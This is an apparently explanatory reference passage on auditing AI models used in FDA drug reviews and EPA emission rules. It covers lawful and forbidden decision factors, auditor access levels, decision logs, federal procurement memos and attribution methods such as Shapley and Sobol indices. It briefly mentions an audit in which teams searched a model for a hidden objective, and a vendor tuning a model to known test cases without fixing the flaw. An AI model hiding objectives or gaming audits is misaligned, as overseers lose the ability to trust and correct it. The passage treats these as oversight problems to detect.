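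**The sponsor's size** is not a ground for refusal either. Section 355 also requires the FDA to issue guidance for application reviewers on topics including "lack of bias and conflict of interest." But size may be related to a lawful factor, since a small company may have less manufacturing experience, and poor manufacturing controls are a ground for refusal. The FDA can, however, judge those controls from the application and from inspections. If a model rates a small company's controls below a large company's when the documentation is identical, it is responding to size itself.

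**Another sponsor's confidential data.** This factor is the least settled of the three. The law generally bars using one sponsor's application to review another's, but the statute provides a way for an applicant to rely on studies that it neither ran nor has a right to use. Such an applicant must state its position on the patents that cover the earlier drug. If it claims that a patent is invalid or not infringed by its drug, and the patent's owner sues within 45 days, approval generally must wait 30 months unless a court rules sooner. Patents can therefore lawfully delay an approval, even though they are not evidence about safety.

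A harder case would arise if a competitor's confidential file suggested that a whole class of compounds damages the liver. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, as reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), lets the FDA use new information "with respect to such drug" when it considers withdrawing an approval. Subsection (d) uses the same phrase for information outside an application. A finding about the whole class might count as information about each drug in it, but the competitor would object to having its private studies used to judge someone else's product. An auditor should treat such data as forbidden unless the FDA's lawyers can identify the legal basis for using it, and should record that the point is open to dispute.

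Whether a variable is required, permitted or forbidden can also depend on the stage of review. A drug for a serious disease or an unmet medical need may qualify for faster review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*. A model that helps decide which drugs are reviewed first could properly use a lack of other treatments in ways that would be wrong for a model that checks whether a drug's tests were adequate.

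### Cost under the Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act's rules about cost vary by section. Section 111 covers standards for new industrial plants, including gas turbines. The EPA must base these limits on the "best system of emission reduction" that it finds has been adequately demonstrated. It must consider the cost of the reduction, energy needs and side effects other than air pollution, and it may set different limits for different types and sizes of plant. The agency relied on both cost and plant size in its January 2026 turbine rule.

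An ambient air standard, by contrast, limits pollution in outdoor air rather than what any one plant may emit. The EPA must set it at a level "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety. States have the main responsibility for deciding which sources must cut their emissions, and by how much, to meet the standard.

In the Supreme Court's *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), businesses and several states argued that the EPA should be able to consider cost here too, partly because a very strict standard might close whole industries and the resulting poverty could make people ill. The Court accepted that this could happen but ruled against them. Congress had known of the danger and had provided for it elsewhere, for example by allowing the EPA to waive some deadlines. In many other parts of the Act, it had also explicitly told the EPA to consider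 cost. The Court found it implausible that Congress would have granted such an important power through words as modest as "requisite" and "adequate margin."

The challengers also suspected that the EPA was already secretly considering cost. The Court replied in a footnote that this suspicion had no bearing on what the statute meant, but that proof of it would be grounds for canceling the standards, because the EPA's Administrator would not have followed the law. This is about as close as the Supreme Court has come to describing what an audit for hidden variables might uncover. The justices presumably had in mind officials who knew they were considering cost. Their reasoning would seem to apply equally if a model had brought cost into the decision without the officials' knowledge, but the Court had no such case before it.

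Cost data could easily reach a model used for this work. The Act requires the EPA to send states information about the cost of pollution controls, and requires the agency's scientific advisers to report on the economic effects of different ways of meeting a standard. A search tool connected to the agency's files might retrieve either kind of document. The Court also noted that the EPA need not respond to comments about cost when it sets an ambient standard. A tool that set such comments aside would be working correctly in that rulemaking, but could cause the EPA to overlook a required factor in a turbine rule.

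The Supreme Court's *Michigan v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2015) concerned a third part of the Act, on hazardous pollutants such as mercury. The EPA could regulate power plants under this program only if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary," and it decided that cost was irrelevant to that finding. The EPA estimated that the rule would cost power plants $9.6 billion a year and yield $4 million to $6 million in measurable benefits from lower emissions of hazardous pollutants. Including the accompanying reductions in other pollutants raised the benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion, but the EPA had not based its finding on those reductions. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the agency had to give at least some consideration to cost.

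The dissenting justices thought that the EPA could leave cost to later stages. The majority answered that some of the later standards would apply to plants regardless of cost. Once the EPA decides to regulate, it must set a minimum standard based on what the cleanest 12% of similar sources already achieve. It must consider cost again only if it goes beyond that minimum. Because the status of cost changes twice within one program, a model that helps at several stages would need a separate list of factors for each stage.

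Neither the ambient provision nor the power-plant provision mentions cost, but the Court interpreted the two omissions in opposite ways. It explained that protecting public health is a specific criterion that does not include cost, while "appropriate" is a broad word that naturally covers all the relevant factors. An auditor can use the same distinction when a statute does not mention a variable.

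### The factor table and testable statements

The table below applies these rules to the two invented cases and adds the ambient standard for comparison. In the drug column, "forbidden" means that the variable cannot be a reason to refuse approval.

| Variable | Drug approval | Section 111 limit | Ambient standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of harm to health | Required | Required for side effects of the control equipment | Required |
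| Evidence that the drug or equipment works | Required | Required | Not a basis for the level; relevant to state plans |
| Price or compliance cost | Forbidden | Required | Forbidden |
| Company's name or size | Forbidden | Plant size permitted; the owner's name is not a listed factor | Not a listed factor |
| Another company's confidential data | Forbidden unless the statute provides a route | Permitted as evidence of what existing plants achieve | Not a listed factor; the level rests on published health criteria |

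An auditor can turn an entry into a test by specifying which fact to change, what to hold constant and which output to watch. The rows on cost, company and confidential data lead to these statements:

- Changing only the compliance cost must not change the recommended ambient level.
- Under section 111, a large enough rise in the cost of control equipment, with its performance held constant, must change the recommended limit, or else the record must show that staff considered cost at another step.
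- Changing only the sponsor's name and size must not change the deficiencies that the drug-application reader lists, their order or its recommendation.
- Giving the drug-application reader access to another sponsor's confidential file must not change its output, unless the application lawfully relies on the studies in that file.

The two requirements about cost are opposite, so if one EPA office borrowed a model from another, the same behavior could be lawful in one office and unlawful in the other. The test for a required factor also needs to cover a wide range of values. A model that considers cost might give the same result after a 5% increase because the equipment was still affordable.

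"Must not change" here means must not change systematically, so chance variation between runs does not count. The auditor should also decide in advance how large a shift would matter. A model that moved one spelling mistake from ninth to tenth place on its list would technically fail the third test, but that shift would not lead anyone to refuse a drug.

### Who decides what the statute means

Some entries in the table depend on how someone interprets a statute, and since 2024 the agency's own interpretation has carried less authority. For 40 years, under the Chevron doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) explains that courts must now use their independent judgment about what a federal statute means.

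An auditor therefore can't treat an FDA or EPA memo as settling which factors the law allows, though the memo may still be good evidence. In Loper Bright, the Supreme Court said that an agency's interpretation can be especially useful if it dates from about the time of the statute and has stayed the same since. An interpretation that changes with each administration deserves less confidence. The auditor should record the date and legal authority for every entry and, where the meaning is disputed, report the result under each plausible interpretation.

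Agencies still have considerable room for judgment. The Court explained that review of policymaking and fact-finding remains deferential, and that Congress can give an agency discretion by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable." One of its examples was the power-plant provision from Michigan v. EPA. A court would decide for itself whether that provision requires the EPA to consider cost, but would give the agency more freedom over how to consider it.

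### Proxies, weights and unlisted variables

A proxy may carry both lawful and unlawful information. In the invented gas-turbine case, a plant's location can reflect both air temperature and ownership. Marking location as permitted in the table would hide the fact that it can reflect ownership. The auditor should list the two kinds of information separately, then use statistical methods to estimate how much each contributes.

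The law on proxies is clearer for required factors than for forbidden ones. In Michigan v. EPA, the dissent argued that the minimum standards already reflected cost, since operators of the cleanest plants must have considered it when they chose their equipment. The Supreme Court majority disagreed because those operators might have been obeying other rules that ignored cost, and such "attenuated connections" did not amount to the thorough consideration of cost that the dissent claimed. An agency would therefore be unwise to argue that its model considered cost just because one of the inputs was correlated with it. The case did not settle whether an equally weak correlation would be enough to show reliance on a forbidden factor.

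A model can also give a lawful factor far too much or too little weight. Misleading labeling is a ground for refusing a drug, so the drug-application reader may list an ambiguous sentence on the label. But regularly ranking such sentences above deaths in the main trial would be indefensible, even if every item on the list were lawful. Statutes rarely specify weights. In Michigan v. EPA, the Court required the EPA to consider cost but did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis, and it let the agency decide, within reasonable limits, how to account for cost. The auditor can measure and report how much each factor changes the output, but experts in the field will usually have to judge whether that amount is reasonable.

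Many things that might influence a language model appear in no statute, such as the tone of the writing, the length of a file or the order of its documents. The law gives a closed list of grounds for refusing to approve a drug, and awkward style is not on it, so style should not make a deficiency look worse. But some details that seem just as trivial do matter legally. The FDA can refuse to file an application that is not in the required form or that lacks a complete environmental assessment, according to the eCFR. An auditor testing the effect of formatting would therefore need to keep every version within the filing rules, because otherwise the model's objection might be correct.

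When a law uses a broad word like "appropriate," a variable it doesn't list could still be relevant, so the auditor has to ask how the variable relates to the purpose of the decision. If nobody at the agency can name a connection, the auditor should report the variable as unexplained rather than unlawful, because the evidence doesn't establish that it is unlawful.

### Value judgments

Two models could consider the same lawful factors and still recommend different ambient standards. As the challengers in Whitman pointed out, ozone and fine particles can harm health at any concentration above zero, so the EPA has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The Supreme Court held that Congress did not have to supply a "determinate criterion" for that decision. Drug reviewers face a similar problem when they weigh liver injuries against extra months of life.

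The table cannot settle such a choice, but an auditor can show how the model makes it. In the invented drug case, the auditor could gradually raise the number of serious liver injuries in a file until the recommendation changed from approval to refusal. The test might show that the model recommends approval with up to three such injuries per 1,000 patients if the drug adds two months of survival (these figures are also invented). Reviewers could then decide whether they agree with that tradeoff.

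In *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, Orbea and Froude propose that the more Congress leaves value judgments to an agency, the more closely courts should examine how many of them AI made. Both lawyers work for Democracy Forward, the group that obtained the SweetREX presentation. They are less concerned about AI that summarizes documents or retrieves facts for experts, who can check the results themselves. They may be too lenient about summaries, since describing liver injuries as "manageable" is already part of the judgment. Their concern about delegated value judgments would be weaker if officials had decided for themselves how many injuries to accept for a given gain in survival and told the model to apply that tradeoff. An auditor could check this by comparing the model's written instructions with the point at which its recommendation changes.

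## Getting access to the model, its data and its logs

To compare a model's written instructions with its behavior, an auditor needs the instructions and a working copy of the model, but may start with neither. The vendor usually controls the model, and the agency has whatever records it kept of how staff used the model. Outsiders may have only a paragraph about it in a public inventory.

### Levels of access

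Much of the vocabulary for describing an auditor's access comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the internal activations (the numbers a model calculates while it processes an input) and the ability to train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access covers documentation, code, training data and details of how an organization uses the system. The table below splits outside-the-box access into several rows because the agency normally holds the logs and the vendor holds the training data.

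| Access | Question it can answer | What the auditor still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Published description (inventory entries, vendor's summary of the model) | Does the agency use a model, and for what? | How the model treats any particular file |
| Black-box queries | Does changing the sponsor's name change the output? | Why it changes, and what untested inputs would do |
| Logs and prompts | What did the model read and write in this decision, and what did staff change? | What it would have written if one fact had been different |
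| Training data | Did one company supply most of the turbine measurements? | Whether the model learned to depend on that company's data |
| White-box access | Does the model register the sponsor's identity internally, and does that affect its answer? | Whether staff followed the answer |

An auditor can have one kind of access without having the kinds listed above it in the table. For example, the FDA may have complete logs from the months when Elsa ran on Claude, even though its staff can no longer query that model.

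When Casper and colleagues wrote, outside audits of the leading commercial models had mostly relied on black-box access, which they argued was insufficient for several reasons. One is that there are far too many possible inputs to test them all, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. An auditor who suspects 40 facts in a drug application can change them one at a time in 40 comparisons, but would need another 780 to change every possible pair.

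Black-box access also prevents auditors from testing the parts of a system separately. If the hypothetical drug-application reader gives a different answer when the sponsor's name changes, auditors can't tell whether the language model caused the difference or the search software retrieved different documents. A vendor that knows the test cases can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the flaw.

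*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, because the results reflect how the system would actually behave, the same method works on any kind of model, and the risks are lower than with deeper access. This is compatible with what Casper and colleagues argue, since they never suggested that auditors should stop sending queries. Their argument has since received some experimental support. When Anthropic had teams search a model for a hidden objective, the only team without the model's weights or training data failed to find it.

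Black-box queries would probably be enough to detect the sponsor effect, because the auditor already knows which fact to change. Deeper access becomes more valuable when nobody has guessed which factor is influencing the model. The logs may matter more than either when the agency has already made the decision under review.

### The records needed to re-run a decision

Suppose a company claims that the FDA refused its drug last spring because of a model's bias. To test the claim, an auditor has to recreate what the model received. For a language model, the agency would need to have kept:

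- the exact model version, since one product name can cover many versions;
- the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question) and the settings of any custom agent;
- the reviewer's own questions, in order;
- the retrieved documents, as the text the model received and not merely as links to files that may have changed;
- the sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words;
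- every output, including those the reviewer discarded;
- the human edits, with the times at which staff made them.

Auditing a numerical model requires a different file. For the invented gas-turbine model, it would contain the measurements, code, software versions and fitted formula, along with any versions that EPA staff tried and rejected. With these, another analyst should be able to reproduce the estimated limit almost exactly.

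A language model may not reproduce its old answer even from a perfect file, so the auditor should run the model on the file many times. In an invented example, the model recommended refusing a company's application last spring. If it recommends refusal in 190 of 200 new runs, the original answer was typical. If it does so in only 20, the original answer was unusual, and the company's complaint should be that the agency relied on a single run. Repeating the runs with another sponsor's name would then test the claim of bias.

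An auditor should not assume that an agency's ordinary computer logs contain any of this. FedScoop's *OMB swaps Biden-era cyber memo for new prioritized logging tactic* describes how the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced a broad federal requirement to retain log data with one based on risk. That policy concerns cybersecurity events, such as signs of an intrusion, and gives agencies no obvious reason to save a reviewer's prompts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2023 that more than a dozen agencies had not met even the older rule's most basic logging requirements.

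### When the model changes or disappears

If a vendor retires a model, an auditor could still use its saved outputs to check whether the drug-application reader recommended refusal more often for small companies than for large ones. But small companies may have submitted weaker applications, and the auditor could no longer test whether company size itself mattered by giving the model the same file under another company's name. An update can cause the same problem less visibly if the vendor replaces the model but keeps the product's name.

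When an agency replaces a model, testing the successor is a poor substitute for testing the original. The FDA's Elsa, for example, apparently moved from Claude to Gemini, and it was the FDA's parent department, not the vendor, that ended access to Claude.

Federal purchasing policy partly addresses this. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, says agencies' purchasing procedures should keep the components needed to operate and monitor an AI system available for as long as necessary. It also encourages agencies to require vendors to return to an earlier version if a new one fails to meet performance standards, and to consider requiring notice before new features are added. None of these terms guarantees that a version will still be available when a lawsuit ends. A contract could do so by requiring the vendor to store a frozen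 copy for a fixed number of years and run an auditor's tests on it, so the weights would never have to leave the vendor's servers.

M-25-22 has firmer requirements for testing a model in current use. Contracts must let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly. Vendors must either give the agency the access and time to do so or run the tests themselves under close supervision. An agency that runs its own evaluation must use data it has defined, and the vendor should not be able to see that data. These terms apply to contracts from solicitations issued at least 180 days after April 3, 2025, and to older contracts when an agency exercises an option to renew or extend them.

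### Commercial purchases and negotiated contracts

How much an agency can demand depends partly on how it buys the model. In the Notice & Comment essay that discussed SweetREX, James Goodwin and Arvind Salem blame Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook. Part 12 covers commercial products and is the most common route for buying AI. It grew out of a 1994 law meant to make the government buy more like a business. Agencies must research the market and buy a commercial product if a suitable one exists, generally on terms customary for other buyers.

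A vendor selling under Part 12 can refuse to give the government broader rights than its other customers get. Goodwin and Salem conclude that Part 12 is badly suited to compelling disclosure of weights, training data or audit logs. They recommend that agencies use Part 15 when AI supports a regulatory decision, because it lets officials negotiate tailored terms on training and auditing.

There is a good case for commercial buying, because an agency gets a working product quickly and doesn't have to pay a company to develop one. Language models also improve so fast that an agency could negotiate for months and end up buying a model its maker has already replaced. Popular commercial models also attract outside scrutiny. Arcuschin and colleagues could test models that anyone can pay to use, but few outsiders could test one built for a single agency. Goodwin and Salem themselves accept that nobody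 benefits if routine purchases take months, and suggest a streamlined form of Part 15 for AI.

They go too far in claiming that agencies generally cannot buy the underlying model under Part 12, use it in rulemaking and still comply with the Administrative Procedure Act. Much of the re-run file comes from the agency's own use of the model, and queries can reveal an improper influence without disclosure from the vendor. Training data, which they regard as a minimum, would not by itself show that a factor had affected a rule. Their argument is strongest for white-box access and old versions of a model, because only the vendor can supply those.

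Access depends on bargaining power as well as the choice of rules. Tillipman's *Abdicated Judgment* is about AI that evaluates bids for government contracts, but the purchasing problem is the same. Commercial licenses often restrict access to training data, documentation and internal logs, and agencies rarely press for more. An executive order directs them to buy commercial products as far as practicable. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies, has also signed government-wide deals with leading AI companies at below-market prices, on the companies' standard terms. Tillipman adds that many purchasing officials would lack the expertise to use the technical details if they got them.

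In March 2026, GSA proposed a contract clause that would bind vendors directly on matters such as control of data. Technology companies objected that it threatened their intellectual property and contained vague requirements. An agency could avoid some of this conflict by buying a general chat assistant on commercial terms and negotiating a separate contract for any tool whose output will enter drug reviews or rules. That contract could require a few specific things, such as exportable logs and notice of updates, rather than everything the vendor knows.

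### High-impact AI under M-25-21

OMB's main memo on how agencies use AI is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effects on matters such as health, safety or critical infrastructure. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document that they were following these practices. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop it.

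Before anyone uses the tool, the agency must test it under conditions that reflect the real task and complete an impact assessment. The assessment must include a summary of the training data and comments from a reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the tool. The agency must then monitor the tool, train staff, maintain human oversight and, where appropriate, give affected people a way to seek human review. If the agency lacks access to the source code, model or data, OMB tells it to query the system and observe the outputs, or give test data to the vendor and obtain the results. So an agency can satisfy the testing requirement with black-box access alone.

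OMB lists 15 categories of AI use that it presumes to be high-impact when the AI is a principal basis for a decision. The list does not include approving new drugs or drafting regulations. The closest entries concern the diagnosis and treatment of patients and the safety of hazardous chemicals. The list is not exhaustive, and an agency must still apply the general definition of high-impact AI.

The hypothetical gas-turbine model seems to meet that definition, since the EPA bases a binding limit on its output and the limit affects both public health and power plants. Its simplicity would not exempt it, because OMB states that no system is too simple to count as AI. The drug-application reader is a harder case, because the FDA could argue that reviewers reach their own conclusions, so the model's list is not a principal basis for them. Human oversight alone does not exempt a tool, but OMB accepts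 that AI can be part of a decision process without being a principal basis for the result.

This leaves agencies considerable room to classify their own tools. Hiring is one of the 15 listed categories, yet the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised in August 2026 that AI which helps evaluate job applicants likely isn't high-impact, the category that needs extra risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). An agency that decides a listed use isn't high-impact must explain why in writing and publish a summary. The memo doesn't require this for an unlisted use, such as drug review, so an auditor may find no record of why a tool didn't get the extra risk management.

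Some high-impact tools don't have to follow all of the practices. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them, and that officer can waive requirements that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency has to publish a summary of each waiver, so an auditor can start with those summaries.

M-25-21 could help an auditor more directly if EPA staff had written the gas-turbine model. It requires agencies to share custom-developed AI code, including model weights, across the government and, where practicable, to release it as open-source software. It allows exceptions for legal restrictions, contracts and risks to security or the agency's mission, but a formula fitted to emissions measurements might qualify for release.

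### Vendor disclosures under M-26-04

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025) applies to language models that agencies buy, whether or not they are high-impact. It carries out an executive order against "woke AI" and sets two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality." When agencies invite offers, they must ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report outputs that violate the principles, and a summary document about the model, system or data.

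An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it, including system prompts, results of bias tests and any filters or further training that a reseller has added. One of OMB's examples is a test with pairs of prompts on political topics, which resembles a test that changes only a sponsor's name. But OMB advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as weights.

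The memo's two principles do not mention favoritism toward companies. The FDA could argue that a model that rates the same liver findings as mild for one sponsor and serious for another lacks the "objectivity" that truth-seeking requires. On that basis, it could request tests of sponsor effects and make compliance a condition of payment. The gas-turbine model is outside the memo's main requirements because it is not a language model.

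Both memos appear to remain in force. The Department of Energy (2026) issued an acquisition letter in May to implement M-26-04, and the Pentagon followed with contract templates in October (The Vanguard USA, *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, 2026). The later order on "Super Intelligence" terminology does not require agencies to reissue older documents, according to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026). M-26-04 expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise.

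### The FDA's framework for sponsors' models

The FDA has proposed a more detailed method for judging AI, but for models whose results companies submit to it. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, asks whether a model's output is credible for one particular use. It has seven steps, each shown here with how the FDA might apply it to the invented drug-application reader:

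1. **Define the question.** Which deficiencies does this application contain?
2. **Define the context of use**, meaning what the model does and what other evidence people will consider. Here, reviewers see the model's list first and then examine the application themselves.
3. **Assess the risk.** This combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. A missed safety problem could injure patients, so the consequences are serious even if reviewers limit the model's influence.
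4. **Plan how to establish credibility.** The plan describes the model, its training data and its tests, with more rigor for higher risks. The FDA could include a test that changes only the sponsor's name.
5. **Carry out the plan.**
6. **Document the results**, including any departures from the plan.
7. **Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.** If it isn't, the remedies include giving the model less influence, adding controls or testing it more rigorously.

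Nothing technical prevents the FDA from using these steps on Elsa. It would have to repeat them for each use, because a model adequate for tidying a memo may not be adequate for ranking safety problems. It might also struggle with step 4, because a vendor selling on commercial terms may not describe its training data in the detail the FDA would like from a sponsor. In step 7, the agency would be judging its own tool, whereas a sponsor has to persuade the FDA.

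The framework also covers credibility but not legality. A model could predict approval decisions accurately by relying partly on a company's reputation, so the FDA would need to add the list of required, permitted and forbidden factors to its plan.

The FDA issued the framework as a draft for comment, and FDA guidance does not bind sponsors even in final form. Bilodeau reported in July 2026 that, after the agency's AI leaders left, some people worried about whether clear guidance on AI would follow. A sponsor or auditor relying on the framework should first check whether the FDA has finalized or revised it.

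### Audits and trade secrets

A vendor has legitimate reasons to protect its weights, since anyone who copied them could run the model without paying for it. But an auditor usually only needs to use the weights, and Casper and colleagues describe an interface through which auditors can run white-box tests on the vendor's servers without copying the model. In another version, auditors develop their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. Such interfaces were still an open research problem when Casper and colleagues wrote, partly because some internal measurements could let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

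Auditors could also work in a secure room at the vendor's offices. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. The legal terms could follow those for financial auditors, which include confidentiality clauses and rules against conflicts of interest. The cost of these arrangements might be justified for a model that helps decide which safety problems reviewers see first, but not for a tool that formats meeting notes.

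A realistic test of the model that reads drug applications uses real applications, which contain sponsors' unpublished trial data and manufacturing details. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for government employees to disclose such information without legal authority. FDA staff could run an outside auditor's tests and hand over only the results, or the auditor could write fictional applications. Fictional applications are safer to share but may lack the clues to a sponsor's identity that affect the model.

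Under OMB memo M-25-22, the vendor shouldn't see the test files, which is difficult if the model runs on the vendor's computers. OMB suggests that agencies consider a testing environment on their own networks. It also forbids contracts that stop an agency from disclosing test results internally, but it has no comparable rule for disclosing them to the public. An agency that wants to publish its findings should secure that right before it signs the contract.

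### Who could carry out the audit

The reviewer required by M-25-21 is the easiest auditor to arrange and already has access to the agency's staff and files. But M-25-21 requires a reviewer only for high-impact tools, and the reviewer works for the agency that wants to use them. Even a reviewer who did not build Elsa may hesitate to tell the FDA's leaders that it favors large companies.

An inspector general works within a department but is more independent, with separate legal authority to examine its records and the power to subpoena documents from companies. GAO is more independent still, because it works for Congress and has its own statutory right to agency records. It can also compare agencies, which would help if several used the same commercial model. Either office could obtain prompts, drafts and edit histories that outsiders would struggle to get. A demand for a vendor's weights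 would be more likely to end in a dispute over trade secrets, and both offices would need specialists to analyze the weights.

Contracted outsiders could supply that expertise, but their access would depend on the contract, and they might hope for more work from the agency or the vendor. An inspector general could reduce these problems by choosing and paying the specialists and using the office's authority to get the records. The published report should describe what access the specialists had, because a finding of no sponsor effect is much weaker evidence if it comes from 50 queries to a public chatbot than if it comes from tests on the archived version with the original prompts and documents.

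## Measuring which inputs drive a numerical model

An auditor who has the invented gas-turbine model and its data can change a turbine's fuel or location, rerun the calculation and see how the estimate changes. "How much location matters" could mean how much accuracy the model would lose without it, how much it added to one turbine's estimate, or how much of the variation among all estimates comes from it. Each question needs its own method, and the answers can differ without any of them being wrong.

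### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on one input. The auditor takes the table of measured turbines and shuffles a single column, such as load, so that each turbine gets another turbine's load and keeps everything else. If the model's errors grow, it was using load. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call the result model reliance and define it as a ratio:

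model reliance = average error after shuffling ÷ average error before shuffling

Error is commonly measured as the squared difference between the predicted and measured values. A ratio of 1 means that shuffling doesn't change the error, and a ratio of 2 means that shuffling doubles it.

The invented formula from the start of this reference (emissions = 3 + 0.04 × load + 0.05 × temperature) can serve as a test. Suppose load varies evenly between 50 and 100 percent, temperature varies evenly and independently between 10 and 30 degrees Celsius, and measurements scatter around the formula with an average squared error of 0.5. Shuffling load raises that error to about 1.17, a reliance of 2.3. Shuffling temperature raises it to about 0.67, a reliance of 1.3. Load again ranks above temperature.

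Permutation importance can miss arbitrary favoritism, because favoritism does not make a model more accurate. This is a serious weakness in an audit of hidden variables. Suppose the gas-turbine model adds 0.5 parts per million (ppm) to the estimate for every turbine that one company owns, and that ownership has nothing to do with emissions. Before shuffling, the model is wrong by an extra 0.5 ppm for that company's turbines. After shuffling, it is wrong by the same amount for an equal number of other turbines. The average error stays the same, so the reliance is 1, even though the company's name changes the estimate for every turbine it owns.

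The auditor can fix this by shuffling ownership and recording how much the predictions change, whether or not accuracy falls. Fisher and colleagues credit this approach to earlier work by Datta and colleagues. A third variant is to refit the model without the input and compare the two versions. This shows whether the agency needed the input, but not how much the original model used it, because the refitted model may draw the same information from other inputs.

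### Shapley values

A company may be less interested in averages than in its own turbine. Suppose EPA staff have added the estimated cost of control equipment to the model's inputs, and the model predicts 10 ppm more for one large turbine than for a typical one, which serves as the baseline. The auditor runs the model with each input at its baseline value or at the turbine's actual value. These figures are invented:

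| Inputs changed from the baseline | Increase in the estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0 ppm |
| Turbine size only | 4 ppm |
| Cost estimate only | 2 ppm |
| Both | 10 ppm |

The separate effects add up to 6 ppm, so the other 4 ppm appear only when size and cost change together. Perhaps operators choose weaker controls when the equipment is expensive, and the difference is greater on a large turbine.

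Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, they are a form of attribution, which divides the output among the inputs. The method brings in the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds:

share of an input = average over all orders of (estimate with that input and those before it − estimate with only those before it)

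If size comes first, it adds 4 ppm and cost then adds 6. If cost comes first, it adds 2 ppm and size then adds 8. The share for size is the average of 4 and 8, or 6 ppm, and the share for cost is the average of 6 and 2, or 4 ppm. The shares add up to the full 10 ppm. Each input receives half of the joint 4 ppm because that amount goes to whichever input comes second, and there is no reason to favor either order. The equal split is a convention and doesn't mean that size and cost each caused half of the joint effect.

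Returning cost to its baseline value lowers this turbine's estimate by 6 ppm, from 10 to 4, not by the 4 ppm share assigned to cost. Raising cost alone from the baseline adds 2 ppm. The shares also depend on the baseline. If the turbine is compared with one of the same large size and typical costs, the difference is only 6 ppm, all of it due to cost. An agency could honestly report the contribution of cost as 4 ppm or 6 ppm, so an auditor should publish the runs along with the shares. The shares describe only how the model behaves, so they are not evidence that expensive equipment causes higher emissions.

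With two inputs the auditor needs four runs, but 20 inputs have more than a million combinations. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact calculation is "NP-hard," which means that no known method stays fast for every large model. The popular software tool SHAP usually calculates an approximation.

### Sobol indices

Modelers of physical systems often use a different family of measures, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. They let every input vary over a plausible range and ask how much of the resulting variance in the output each input accounts for. For an input X and an output Y, the two main indices are:

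first-order index = Var(E[Y | X]) ÷ Var(Y)

total index = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except X]) ÷ Var(Y)

Here E[Y | X] is the average output when X has a given value and the other inputs vary. The first-order index measures an input's effect on its own, and the total index also includes its interactions with other inputs.

In the turbine example, if size and cost are each equally likely to be at the baseline or the higher value, independently of each other, the four possible increases (0, 4, 2 and 10 ppm) average 4 and have a variance of 14. The average is 1 when size is at its baseline and 7 when size is high. The variance of those two averages is 9, so the first-order index for size is 9/14, or 64%. For cost, the averages are 2 and 6, which gives 4/14, or 29%. The remaining 7% is interaction. The total indices, 71% for size and 36% for cost, add up to more than 100% because each includes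 the interaction. Size looks about twice as important as cost by these indices, although the Shapley shares were 6 to 4. The two methods differ because the Shapley calculation explains one turbine's distance from the baseline, while the Sobol indices describe variation over all the combinations.

The indices depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the inputs. In the load and temperature formula, with the ranges given earlier, load accounts for 80% of the variance and temperature for 20%. If an analyst widens the temperature range from 10 to 30 degrees to −20 to 40 degrees, temperature's share rises to 69%, even though the formula is the same. An auditor should ask where the ranges came from before looking at the indices.

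An assumption that the analyst never varies gets an index of zero, however much it affects the result. The 3 at the start of the emissions formula contributes nothing to the variance, but it may account for most of a clean turbine's predicted emissions. The index formulas also assume that the inputs vary independently, which real inputs rarely do.

### Two models that predict equally well

Correlated inputs cause trouble for all of these methods. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half the turbines in the EPA's data are on the coast, where control equipment is expensive, and half are inland, where it is cheap. There are no exceptions. One model predicts 9 ppm where cost is high and 5 where it is low. A second model ignores cost and predicts 9 ppm on the coast and 5 inland. A third gives cost and region half the effect each. All three make the same prediction for every turbine in the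 data, with an average squared error of 2. Their model reliance looks like this:

| Model | Shuffle cost | Shuffle region | Shuffle both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost model | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Region model | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Mixed model | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The model can rely entirely on cost or not at all and still make the same predictions. If EPA staff refitted the model next year and the software happened to use region instead of cost, no accuracy test would reveal the change. The change could still matter legally, because cost is a required factor here and region may be a proxy for ownership.

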